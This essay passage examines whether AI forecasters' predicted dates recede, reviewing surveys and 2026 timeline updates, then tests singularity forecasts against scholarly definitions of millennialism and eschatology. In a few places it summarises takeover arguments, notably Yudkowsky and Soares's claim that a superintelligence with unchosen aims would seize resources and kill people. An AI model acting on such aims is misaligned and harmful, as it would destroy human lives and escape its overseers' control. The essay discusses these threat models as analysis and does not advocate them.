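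The comparison between experts and others turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The column that Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, for example, a model. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil were therefore in both groups, depending on whether they had given reasons for a particular prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, but *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the finding.

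Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. In his table, "AGI researchers" are people who set out to build a machine with general intelligence.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The group whose careers depended on the machine was the most optimistic, which may mean that its members knew more or that they hoped for more. The cluster remained in every group except the last, although the numbers are small.

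The resemblance to failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it seems. A prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date was less than 22 years away, so the failures in any such collection are mostly short-range forecasts. AI Impacts pointed out that if recent and older predictions had the same spread of time horizons, the failed ones should have shorter horizons than the collection as a whole.

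The best test of the charge is to compare how far ahead the predicted dates were at different times, and here the critics do better. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave dates about equally far ahead. However, most of the forecasters made their predictions within twenty years of one another, which leaves little time for a change to show. The six predictions from before 1980 all gave dates less than thirty years ahead, which supports Platt's memory of the enthusiasts. But when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 63 of his colleagues in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years.

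That would have put human-level AI in the early 2020s. By the early 2010s, surveys commonly gave twenty to forty years, or a date around 2045. Over four decades, the researchers' date had therefore slipped by a little over twenty years, or about half a year per year. This figure is rough because Michie offered no choices between twenty and fifty years. On this estimate, the date receded, but more slowly than it would have if it had stayed a constant distance away, as critics describe.

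Researchers who answer a survey also tend to predict later dates than people who volunteer a prediction. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which cut the collection to 65 entries by removing duplicates and other doubtful cases, found a gap of roughly a decade between surveys and public statements by similar people. Someone who expects AI in 2090 has little reason to write an article about it, so the impression that AI is always twenty years away may come partly from who chooses to make a public prediction.

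### The forecaster's own lifetime

Critics also accuse forecasters of predicting that the singularity will arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007, after Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and each of them expected it around the time they would turn seventy. The story reached Kelly through the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

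Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put human-level AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is about the share one would find if the gaps between predicted date and expected death were spread evenly over fifty years. The law also implies that older forecasters should predict much shorter waits, since they have fewer years left to live. In the AI Impacts data, the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

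Any forecaster of about fifty who says "twenty-five years" will seem to confirm the law, whatever their motive, which helps explain why people believe it anyway. Kurzweil's forecast seems to fit too. He was 51 in 1999, when an American man of that age could expect to live until about 2026, and he predicted human-level AI for 2029.

These tests count against wishful thinking as a general explanation for dates of human-level AI. They don't rule it out for forecasts of mind-copying or longevity escape velocity, which promise survival much more directly. Those were the forecasts Maes examined, and no one has repeated her exercise with data that others can check.

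### Dates that moved closer

Since about 2020, predicted dates have mostly moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project and former OpenAI researcher. His forecasts in 2018 implied even odds of human-level AI by about 2070. By early 2020 the date was about 2050, and by August 2021 it was 2029. The predicted wait fell from 52 years to eight in three years, the opposite of the pattern critics describe.

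Survey estimates changed later and by a smaller amount. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported on a poll from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a larger survey of AI researchers gave a date of 2060 in 2022 and, after the release of ChatGPT, 2047 in 2023.

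Those medians depend heavily on the wording. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from 2,778 researchers. Their median date for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For when machines could do the same for every occupation, it was 2116, although an occupation is only a set of tasks. That 69-year gap is much larger than the 13-year change since 2022. Still, both surveys used the same wording, and the date for occupations also moved earlier, by 48 years, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the two questions and finds the event most likely between 2048 and 2103, which conveys the researchers' uncertainty better than 2047 does.

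The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts that a panel made in April and May. The panel includes superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Panellists predicted when most of the panel would agree that a commercial AI system outperformed a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

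Both dates assume that the event happens before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures give a chance of about 40 per cent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 per cent when the conditional probability is 62.5 per cent, at about 2057, midway between the experts' 50 per cent date (2050) and their 75 per cent date (2065).

The AI Futures Project expects much faster change. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier.

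Then METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled. On 10 November Lifland and colleagues wrote that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. At that point a company would do better with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the boldest of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

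| Forecasters | Year asked | Event | Middle or likeliest date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2012–13 | AI does most professions as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 | about 27–37 |
| AI researchers | 2022 | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 2060 | 38 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050 | 24 |
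| Superforecasters on the same panel | 2026 | The same | 2047 | 21 |
| Sentinel | 2026 | Superhuman AI | about 2028 | about 2 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 2026 | AI replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 | about 1 |

These rows describe different events, so they do not form a single trend. The researchers of 2023 and the experts of 2026 both gave dates 24 years away, but they were different people answering different questions, so the matching gap does not prove that the date recedes.

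Different definitions can explain only part of the disagreement in 2026, however. Beating top experts at virtually everything is harder than beating professionals at the 90th percentile, yet Lifland and colleagues give it about even odds before 2028, while the institute's experts imply about a 20 per cent chance of the easier milestone by 2039. The requirements about cost and the panel's agreement could account for a few years of delay, but hardly for decades. The two groups expect different rates of progress, although the panel answered before METR's report and before most of the year's mathematical results.

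### Learning or shared excitement?

If forecasters are learning, their earlier short-range predictions should have been too slow. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that most were too slow. He had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent a year early and 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven of the most famous in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

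The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made a similar mistake. It predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

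Armstrong and Sotala distrusted the experts mainly because the experts got no feedback. Forecasters now get some every few months, and it has mostly supported earlier dates. But Todd's examples lean towards tests and company revenue, where AI did best. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen. Musk's predicted date for AGI receded by a year, from 2025 to 2026.

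Excitement is harder to rule out as a cause of November's changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected the reactions of forecasters who had reconsidered their dates after reading METR's report. Because they were responding to the same document, their revisions should count as a single piece of evidence. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, most of which pointed to 2027, but these rely heavily on data from a single company. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If it is near the bottom of that range, many of the new dates will have to move back together.

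The report also addresses a narrower question than the one many readers care about. Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed its findings, argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern the automation of AI research and don't show that an automated researcher would soon produce a machine better than people at everything else. Producing one might require data from fields where progress is slow and success is hard to measure. This is a good reason to take the forecast about AI researchers more seriously than the one about all experts.

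Even so, the group had reasons beyond excitement for its November forecasts. Under the group's own model, the speed-up had been very unlikely, and forecasters should revise their views when something that unlikely happens. The group had also moved its dates later during 2025, when progress seemed slower than in its scenario *AI 2027*. People carried along by excitement would be less likely to do that.

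A date one year away is also uncomfortably close, because Lifland and colleagues will have to revise their forecast publicly if no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027. One revision would not prove the critics right, as the forecaster with the forty-year range shows. But if the new date were 2029, and in 2029 it became 2031, it would be fair to say that the predicted date had stopped getting closer.

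## What makes a forecast millennial: the utopian and apocalyptic stories

Scholars of religion call a belief millennial when it combines a near date with certain other features. The term comes from the thousand years for which Christ rules on earth in the Book of Revelation. Critics who compare singularity forecasters with failed prophets usually point to the dates, but a date alone doesn't make a forecast millennial, since astronomers also predict the dates of eclipses.

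### Cohn's five marks

The classic definition comes from Norman Cohn, a British historian who studied medieval Christians who rebelled because they thought the last days had come. Cohn defined millennialism, also called millenarianism, as the expectation of a salvation with five marks, which the encyclopedia entry *New Religious Movements* quotes in full:

- **Collective:** the faithful enjoy it as a group.
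- **Terrestrial:** it happens on this earth and not in heaven.
- **Imminent:** it comes both soon and suddenly.
- **Total:** it brings perfection, "no mere improvement on the present".
- **Miraculous:** supernatural agencies bring it about or help to.

Later scholars found this too narrow. The members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves near San Diego in 1997, thought life on earth was beyond saving and expected to board a spacecraft. Other groups await extraterrestrials who will transform the world by natural means. In *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, Wessinger (2024) therefore allows salvation to be heavenly or incomplete, and requires only that a "divine or superhuman agent" bring it about, with or without human help. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) points out that this definition also covers some "secular" movements, such as those that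 expect help from UFOs.

Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, also distinguishes two kinds of millennialism. In the catastrophic kind, the world is getting worse, and a superhuman agent has to destroy it before creating a better one. In the progressive kind, the world is improving, and people can complete the work themselves if they follow a divine or superhuman plan. Progressive millennialism can also be deadly. Wessinger's examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, and the Khmer Rouge, whose rule killed about two million. In a 2007 column for Locus, the novelist Cory Doctorow combined the two ideas by calling the singularity "the progressive apocalypse".

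Some prophets of catastrophe say that people can still prevent the disaster, a belief Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism. In the late 1980s, for example, members of the Church Universal and Triumphant, an American religious group, recited "decrees" that they believed would ward off nuclear war.

All these definitions include a hope of rescue, so they are hard to apply to a forecast that AI will kill everyone. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) separates fears of technological doom from millenarian belief because millenarians expect a permanent utopia brought by Christ. Crockford (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, uses the word in a "looser sense", for a sudden change that either perfects humanity or destroys it. In this sense, a forecast is millennial if it predicts an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth,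 whether by progress or by catastrophe. The looser sense makes it possible to compare hopeful and fearful forecasts, but it drops salvation and the supernatural, the two features that most clearly made Cohn's rebels religious.

### Hughes's four tendencies

James Hughes, an American sociologist, is a transhumanist, someone who wants to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats* (Hughes, 2008) argues that the millennial impulse appears in many cultures and doesn't need a god, and counts revolutionary socialism and fascism as examples. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) uses "techno-millennial" for the hope that science and technology will bring the just society and long, healthy lives that earlier believers expected from a messiah.

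*James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four tendencies that Hughes warned against: utopian optimism, apocalyptic pessimism, fatalist passivity and exclusive messianism. Hughes's 2012 article gives examples of each. Kurzweil is its utopian optimist, since few others in the movement are as hopeful about the average person's prospects. Its apocalyptic pessimist is Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who thinks machines will probably run out of control.

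The passive tendency is more common. Hughes wrote that most believers in the singularity think wars, bans, energy crises and simple incompetence are unlikely to stop it, much as religious millennialists think prophecy will come true whatever people do. He gave Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute as his example of messianism and called its plan "magical thinking". The small group hoped to build a friendly superintelligence to protect everyone from dangerous ones.

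One person can easily make two of these mistakes at once, because optimism and pessimism are mistakes about the future, while passivity and messianism are mistakes about what people can do. Kurzweil is optimistic and, by Hughes's account, passive. But you can't tell from the list whether anyone has made a mistake, since calling a forecaster too pessimistic, for example, requires an independent estimate of the risk.

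"Magical thinking" is also too harsh. The institute's plan may have been hopeless, but it was a plan to write software, which can fail for ordinary reasons. Hughes led the left wing of the transhumanist movement, so he was not a neutral observer. He describes how libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned in 2009 to push the left off the board of the movement's main association, but he had criticised the institute a year earlier, so that dispute doesn't explain his view.

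### Four forecasts against the five marks

Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's books are the classic texts about the singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is a good choice for a recent optimistic text because its author, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, one of the companies building advanced AI. The best-known recent warning is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that today's training methods give an AI aims that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence with such aims would use the planet's resources for its own ends and kill people in the process.

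**Collective.** Yudkowsky and Soares fit this mark most literally, writing that "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". But Cohn meant a reward for the faithful, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's story the people who saw the danger die with everyone else. The change Vinge describes also affects the whole species and gives no special place to those who expected it.

The optimistic forecasts fit the criterion of collective salvation less clearly. Kurzweil expects the benefits to reach nearly everyone, but Hughes found that most Singularitarians expected "well-wired" people like themselves to do best. Hughes also quotes Moravec's warning that larger minds may consume "humans who dally too long on slow Earth". Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, argues that such salvation is for an elite who can afford the technology. Amodei treats collective salvation as a goal rather than a prediction, since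 he hopes that everyone will benefit but says that fair distribution will take deliberate effort.

All four forecasts are **terrestrial**. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe, and Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would also want the resources of other stars, but in both cases the change begins on earth. Even a mind copied into a computer would need a building and a power supply, unlike a soul in heaven.

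Cohn required the change to be imminent, meaning both soon and sudden, and only Vinge clearly predicted both. He wrote of "the imminent creation by technology" of superhuman minds, and of old rules disappearing "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Kurzweil's date of 2045 was forty years away when he published it, and his curve rises smoothly towards it.

Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. He expected biologists to make 50 to 100 years of progress in the 5 to 10 years after its arrival, and called the result the "compressed 21st century" (quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, 2024). Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, expect the end to be quick once someone has built a superintelligence. They decline to say when that will happen, because they think the outcome is easier to predict than the date.

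A forecast can be millennial even if its date is decades away. Wessinger borrows the term "managed millennialism" from Jacqueline Stone, a scholar of Japanese religions. It describes a salvation near enough that "individual members' efforts make a difference" but not so near that it disrupts daily life. Kurzweil's date of 2045 fits this description well. It was far enough away that his readers could keep their jobs, but near enough to give them a reason to look after their health. He also co-wrote a book on how to live long enough to benefit.

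**Total.** All four expect an enormous change, but none predicts perfection. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that "human life will be irreversibly transformed", but called the new period neither utopian nor dystopian. Vinge imagined a universe "filled with benevolent gods" as one possibility and human extinction as another. Amodei expects cures for most diseases, which would be a vast improvement on the present, but Cohn defined the millennium as perfection rather than improvement. Yudkowsky and Soares predict a total loss.

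None of the four forecasts is **miraculous**. Vinge relied on faster hardware and competition between countries, Kurzweil on the falling price of computing, and Yudkowsky and Soares on the way engineers train neural networks. Amodei argued that experiments, human institutions and the laws of physics would slow down even a country full of geniuses. He also complained about people who talk as if they were bringing about the new world "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". Hughes reports that in a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, more than nine out of ten members expected progress to come from human accomplishment, not divine intervention.

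Under Wessinger's wider definition, it is less clear whether the singularity counts as millennial. A superintelligence would be superhuman by definition, and it would bring about the change, at least after the first step. But in millennial religion the superhuman agents already exist, and believers follow their plan. *New Religious Movements* describes them as beings who are normally unseen but contact certain people. Vinge's superhuman minds did not exist in 1993, so they could not have guided the engineers who were supposed to build them.

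The belief that the singularity is inevitable is the closest thing to such a plan, but Vinge based that belief on ordinary competition. A levelling-off in chip performance would have counted against his singularity, whereas believers in the Second Coming don't expect it to depend on technical progress.

### One threshold, two endings

The utopian and apocalyptic stories both depend on the creation of machines that surpass people, and they are so alike up to that point that Amodei has told both. His first essay, an optimistic one, described "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as a source of cures. Its companion, *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, asked readers to imagine that 50 million minds, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. Fortune (2026) reported his warning that such a country might be "the single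 most serious national security threat" in a century.

In both stories, the change is also close. In the second essay, Amodei put powerful AI perhaps one or two years away, though possibly "considerably further out". Both stories also describe a huge outcome that only a few people see coming. Vinge wrote that in the 1950s "there were very few who saw it". By 2026, belief in superintelligence was no longer limited to a small group, as he had expected.

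Thelot describes a longer plot, common to most millenarian stories, and applies it to AI. It has six steps:

1. The present world is corrupt.
2. A prophet gives warning.
3. A time of suffering begins.
4. The survival of humanity is at stake.
5. A higher power intervenes.
6. A perfect world follows.

In Thelot's AI version of the story, human bodies and minds are flawed, technologists promise to free people from them, workers lose their jobs, and a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone. Then researchers work out how to give AI safe aims, and an age of abundance begins.

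The sequence fits AI only because Thelot combines stories told by people who disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the story will end at the fourth step unless people stop developing AI. Amodei's optimistic essay describes the abundance without requiring a catastrophe first. Thelot says that in both the Christian and the AI story the cataclysm is "necessary for the arrival of paradise", and this is the least accurate part of the comparison. In Revelation, the destruction clears away evil, whereas an AI disaster would not make a later paradise possible. Most people who hope for the good ending want to skip the third and fourth steps.

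The two stories differ most over what people should do. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence, with inspectors to monitor the advanced chips needed to build one. Amodei wants companies to build powerful AI while governments prepare for the dangers. Neither position follows from its forecast alone, since a person might expect extinction and welcome it, or expect paradise and still want to go slowly to make sure of getting there.

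### Speeding up, steering and stopping

The philosopher Nick Land welcomed the darker ending and saw no reason to resist it. At the University of Warwick in the 1990s, he wrote about capitalism and computers as a single process that was escaping human control. In his essay *Meltdown* (1994), he wrote, "Earth is captured by a technocapital singularity" and "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future." The change he forecast is imminent, total and collective, but nobody is saved. Critics later used the name accelerationism for the view that people should intensify such a process. Some left-wing writers also took up the name, but they wanted to use technology to get beyond capitalism.

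Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began online in 2022 among pseudonymous writers. The best known, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The movement's founders argued that physics favours systems that capture and use more energy, that intelligent life does this very well, and that people should therefore help intelligence to grow and spread. They were much more cheerful than Land and thought attempts to slow AI were the real danger.

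This argument doesn't justify its step from what physics favours to what people should do. Buildings also decay under the laws of physics, but nobody concludes that people should stop repairing roofs. If the growth of intelligence is inevitable, it doesn't need supporters. An accelerationist can reply that people can still affect its speed, and that every year of delay means deaths that better medicine would have prevented. That reply is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about benefits and risks rather than on physics.

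The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made that judgement in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists Land and Beff Jezos among its "patron saints". He wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and defined accelerationism as deliberately pushing technology forward "to ensure the fulfillment of the Law of Accelerating Returns". Andreessen thus treated the law as a goal that people might fail to reach, whereas Kurzweil had used it to describe a trend that had continued through wars and depressions.

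It is harder to say whether the manifesto is utopian. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of 14 texts by leading figures in AI, cites it as an example of an "overwhelmingly positive vision" meant to counter darker ones. Ten of the 14 texts combined an almost utopian future with the belief that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. Andreessen, however, wrote that "we are not Utopians". His claim has some basis, because he wants growth to continue forever, so his future has no final, perfect state of the kind Cohn described.

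The Singularitarians had the opposite worry, that technology would go wrong unless someone steered it. The word originally meant anyone who believed in the concept of a singularity. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote a set of principles that narrowed it to activists who work to bring about a singularity that benefits the world. Kurzweil later used it for anyone who understood the singularity and had thought about what it meant for their own life, which requires no activism. The difference showed in public when Kurzweil spoke at futurist events in the early 2000s and Yudkowsky, according to Maisonneuve (2010), "would politely lambaste him from the audience".

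Yudkowsky has expected machines to surpass people since the 1990s, but his advice has reversed as his view of the likely outcome has changed. When he helped to found the Singularity Institute in 2000, he wanted to speed up the arrival of such machines because he assumed that a very intelligent machine would also be good. Within a year he had begun to doubt this, and he turned to the problem of making such a machine friendly. By 2025 he thought that nobody knew how to do so and that everyone should stop trying to build one.

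In Wessinger's terms, Yudkowsky has moved from something like progressive millennialism to something like avertive apocalypticism. Hughes's charge of messianism is also harder to apply to him now. In 2008 Yudkowsky hoped a few programmers would save the world, but the treaty he now wants would depend on governments and inspectors.

### Nuclear war, climate change, the millennium bug and smallpox

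A definition of millennialism can't be used to identify religion if it also fits dangers and projects that nobody considers religious. Four cases test this: a full-scale nuclear war, climate change as most scientists forecast it, the worst predictions about the year-2000 computer bug, and the campaign to eradicate smallpox. In the table, "total" means a complete transformation of life on earth, for better or worse, because none of these cases involved a promise of perfection.

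| Forecast | Collective | Terrestrial | Soon and sudden | Total | Miraculous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Kurzweil | mostly | yes | soon, but gradual | yes | no |
| Amodei (2024) | if people share the benefits | yes | soon, but gradual | partly | no |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | yes | yes | sudden, but undated | yes | no |
| Nuclear war | yes | yes | sudden, but undated | nearly | no |
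| Climate change | yes, but unequally | yes | gradual | partly | no |
| Year-2000 bug | yes | yes | yes | partly | no |
| Smallpox eradication | yes | yes | soon, but gradual | no | no |

Nuclear war closely matches Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast. It could begin on any day, last a few hours and kill billions of people, most of them through the famine that followed. Campaigners have used apocalyptic images to warn of it since 1947, when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* first printed its Doomsday Clock. So if the looser definition makes the AI warning millennial, it also makes warnings of nuclear war millennial, even though generals and physicists take that danger seriously.

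Climate change fits less well because the usual scientific forecast has no single threshold. Each further fraction of a degree does more damage, and there is no date after which action is pointless. Politicians and campaigners do sometimes describe it in the language of catastrophe. Kemp's *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* quotes a 1988 conference declaration that called its risks "second only to a global nuclear war".

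Mascareño (2024), in *Contemporary visions of the next apocalypse*, nevertheless finds the same script in public debate about climate change and AI. Speakers portray a catastrophe as inevitable yet avoidable through action now, which gives the present a moral urgency and helps to justify spending money. "Inevitable yet avoidable" usually means only that disaster will come if nobody changes course, and a doctor's warning to a smoker takes the same form.

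The millennium bug had the most definite date of all. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on the day. The repairs prevented some failures, but countries that had done much less, such as Italy, also had few serious ones. Avertive forecasts, which predict disasters that people can prevent, are hard to score because successful prevention and a false alarm can look the same afterwards.

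The prediction that smallpox would be eradicated was hopeful, but it fails the test of totality because eradication left the rest of life as it was. In 1801 Edward Jenner, who had introduced vaccination, predicted "the annihilation of the Small Pox". In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign that it hoped would, within ten years, free everyone on earth from a disease that had killed hundreds of millions of people. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Amodei's medical forecast is roughly a prediction of many such successes at once, and there is no obvious number of cured diseases at which an improvement becomes a new world.

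So the looser definition is too broad. In a 2007 exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, someone replied to the claim that Singularitarians are cultists by saying that similar arguments could be used against environmentalism, socialism and the animal welfare movement. *Planet in Peril* (2022) treats AI as one of several practical threats, alongside nuclear weapons and pandemics, and concludes that people can overcome them by concerted action. Whether a millennial shape is a reason to doubt a forecast is a separate question, but the label in its looser sense doesn't distinguish forecasts about the supernatural from others.

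The label is more useful for describing how people respond to a forecast. In the 1980s, arms-control negotiators and the Church Universal and Triumphant feared the same missiles, but the negotiators tried to reduce their number while the church's members recited decrees. In 1999, programmers searched code for two-digit dates, while some American evangelicals took the Y2K bug as a sign of the end times and stockpiled food and handguns. Only some of the people who feared each event thought it was part of a sacred plan or that prayer could stop it. Cohn's "miraculous" mark is worth keeping because it distinguishes them from the others.

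In Wessinger's research, millennialists tend to expect more catastrophe when they feel persecuted, and the violent ones, whether catastrophic or progressive, divide the world rigidly into good and evil. This suggests watching for both signs in any movement, whatever it believes. Hughes feared in 2012 that conflict over transhumanism would turn violent. He pointed to anarchist groups that had claimed responsibility for attacks on scientists and named the Singularity Institute as a target. He was puzzled that so few Singularitarians who thought AI might end the world had done more than give a little money to research. By this measure, they resembled Cohn's rebels much less in their actions than in their forecasts.

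A stricter test would produce fewer false matches. In *Apocalypse without God* (2022), the political theorist Ben Jones takes up an old complaint that "secular apocalyptic" is a vague term often used as a rhetorical weapon. He proposes to study only secular thinkers who explicitly refer to religious texts, figures or ideas about the apocalypse. This test would exclude the smallpox campaign but include Kurzweil, because *The Singularity Is Near* contains a picture of him as a street prophet of the end times. He meant the picture as a joke, though, so it is weak evidence for the critics' claim that the idea of the singularity descends from Christian belief.

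## The claim that the singularity is secular eschatology

Eschatology is the part of theology about how the world ends and what comes after. When critics call the singularity a secular eschatology, they may mean that it resembles religious belief about the last days, that it descends from that belief, or that it serves the same purpose in people's lives. They often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

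Resemblance, descent and function don't always go together. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes but no recent common ancestor. "Goodbye" descends from "God be with ye", but an atheist can say it without praying. A football club can give people songs, loyalty and a weekly gathering, as a church can, without having a doctrine about the end of the world.

To show resemblance, a critic has to compare two sets of beliefs and record the differences as carefully as the similarities. To show descent, they have to identify books, teachers or organisations that passed the ideas on, because two people can have the same idea independently. To show function, they have to study believers, because nobody can tell from a book whether its readers find comfort in it.

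### Kurzweil and the Rapture

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, the American evangelical who wrote the bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970). Lindsey expected Christ to lift true believers into the air almost without warning. Seven years of tribulation would follow, with a world ruler who turns out to be the Antichrist, and then nuclear war. Christ would return to rule for a thousand years, and at the end take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth.

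Cole-Turner, a theologian, found that Lindsey and Kurzweil agree that the change will come within a generation, that it will happen in distinct stages, and that people can know the stages in advance. Their time spans also match, but by coincidence. Lindsey allowed about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948, based on the length of a biblical generation. Kurzweil used the price of computing to arrive at a date forty years after his book.

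The differences are at least as large.

| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the change | God | Human inventors, then superhuman intelligence |
| Role of technology | Mostly makes things worse | Brings the change about |
| What people can do | Accept Christ and be saved | Build the machines and merge with them |
| Who benefits | Believers | Nearly everyone alive |
| God | Exists from the beginning | Something like a god appears at the end |

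Kurzweil borrowed from the futurist John Smart the speculation that advanced civilisations make a new universe and leave this one. This also reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture. The images are similar, but Lindsey's believers escape a disaster because of their faith, while Smart's civilisations leave because they have run out of room to think.

The result also depends on which Christian and which futurist one compares. Rick Warren, a pastor who has sold even more books than Lindsey, calls it futile to speculate about when Christ will return. Cole-Turner thought Kurzweil's confidence in a good ending was closer to Warren's than to Lindsey's, and that Vinge, who wasn't sure the new minds would be kind, was more like Lindsey. The phrase "the Rapture for nerds" compares the singularity with one branch of modern Protestantism. The doctrine of the Rapture as a separate event before the tribulation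 spread only from the 1830s, so most Christians in history never expected it.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, found a pattern from early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science books about robotics and AI, including those of Moravec and Kurzweil. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, listed three elements of the pattern: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. In a 2010 book with the same main title, he added a dualist view of the world, which the alienation makes harder to bear. Thelot quotes him as calling what Moravec and Kurzweil imagined a "fantastic paradise".

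Moravec fits the pattern well. In *Mind Children* he describes a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer, simulates each layer in a computer and removes the tissue, until the skull is empty. The patient then wakes up in a new machine body. St Paul also promised believers a new body that would not decay.

But Geraci's terms mean different things when applied to ancient apocalyptic writers and to Moravec. The Book of Daniel comes from a time when a foreign king had banned Jewish worship, and its writers felt alienated from a world that the wicked controlled. Moravec was a successful researcher who complained about slow neurons and early death, and he set minds against bodies rather than good against evil. Each change in meaning is reasonable, but together they make the pattern so broad that it fits almost any hope of improvement. It would fit someone who wants a knee replacement,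 since they are also unhappy with their present body and looking forward to a better one.

Scientists speculate more freely in popular books than in technical papers, so these books show what a few famous researchers hoped for, not what most of their colleagues believed.

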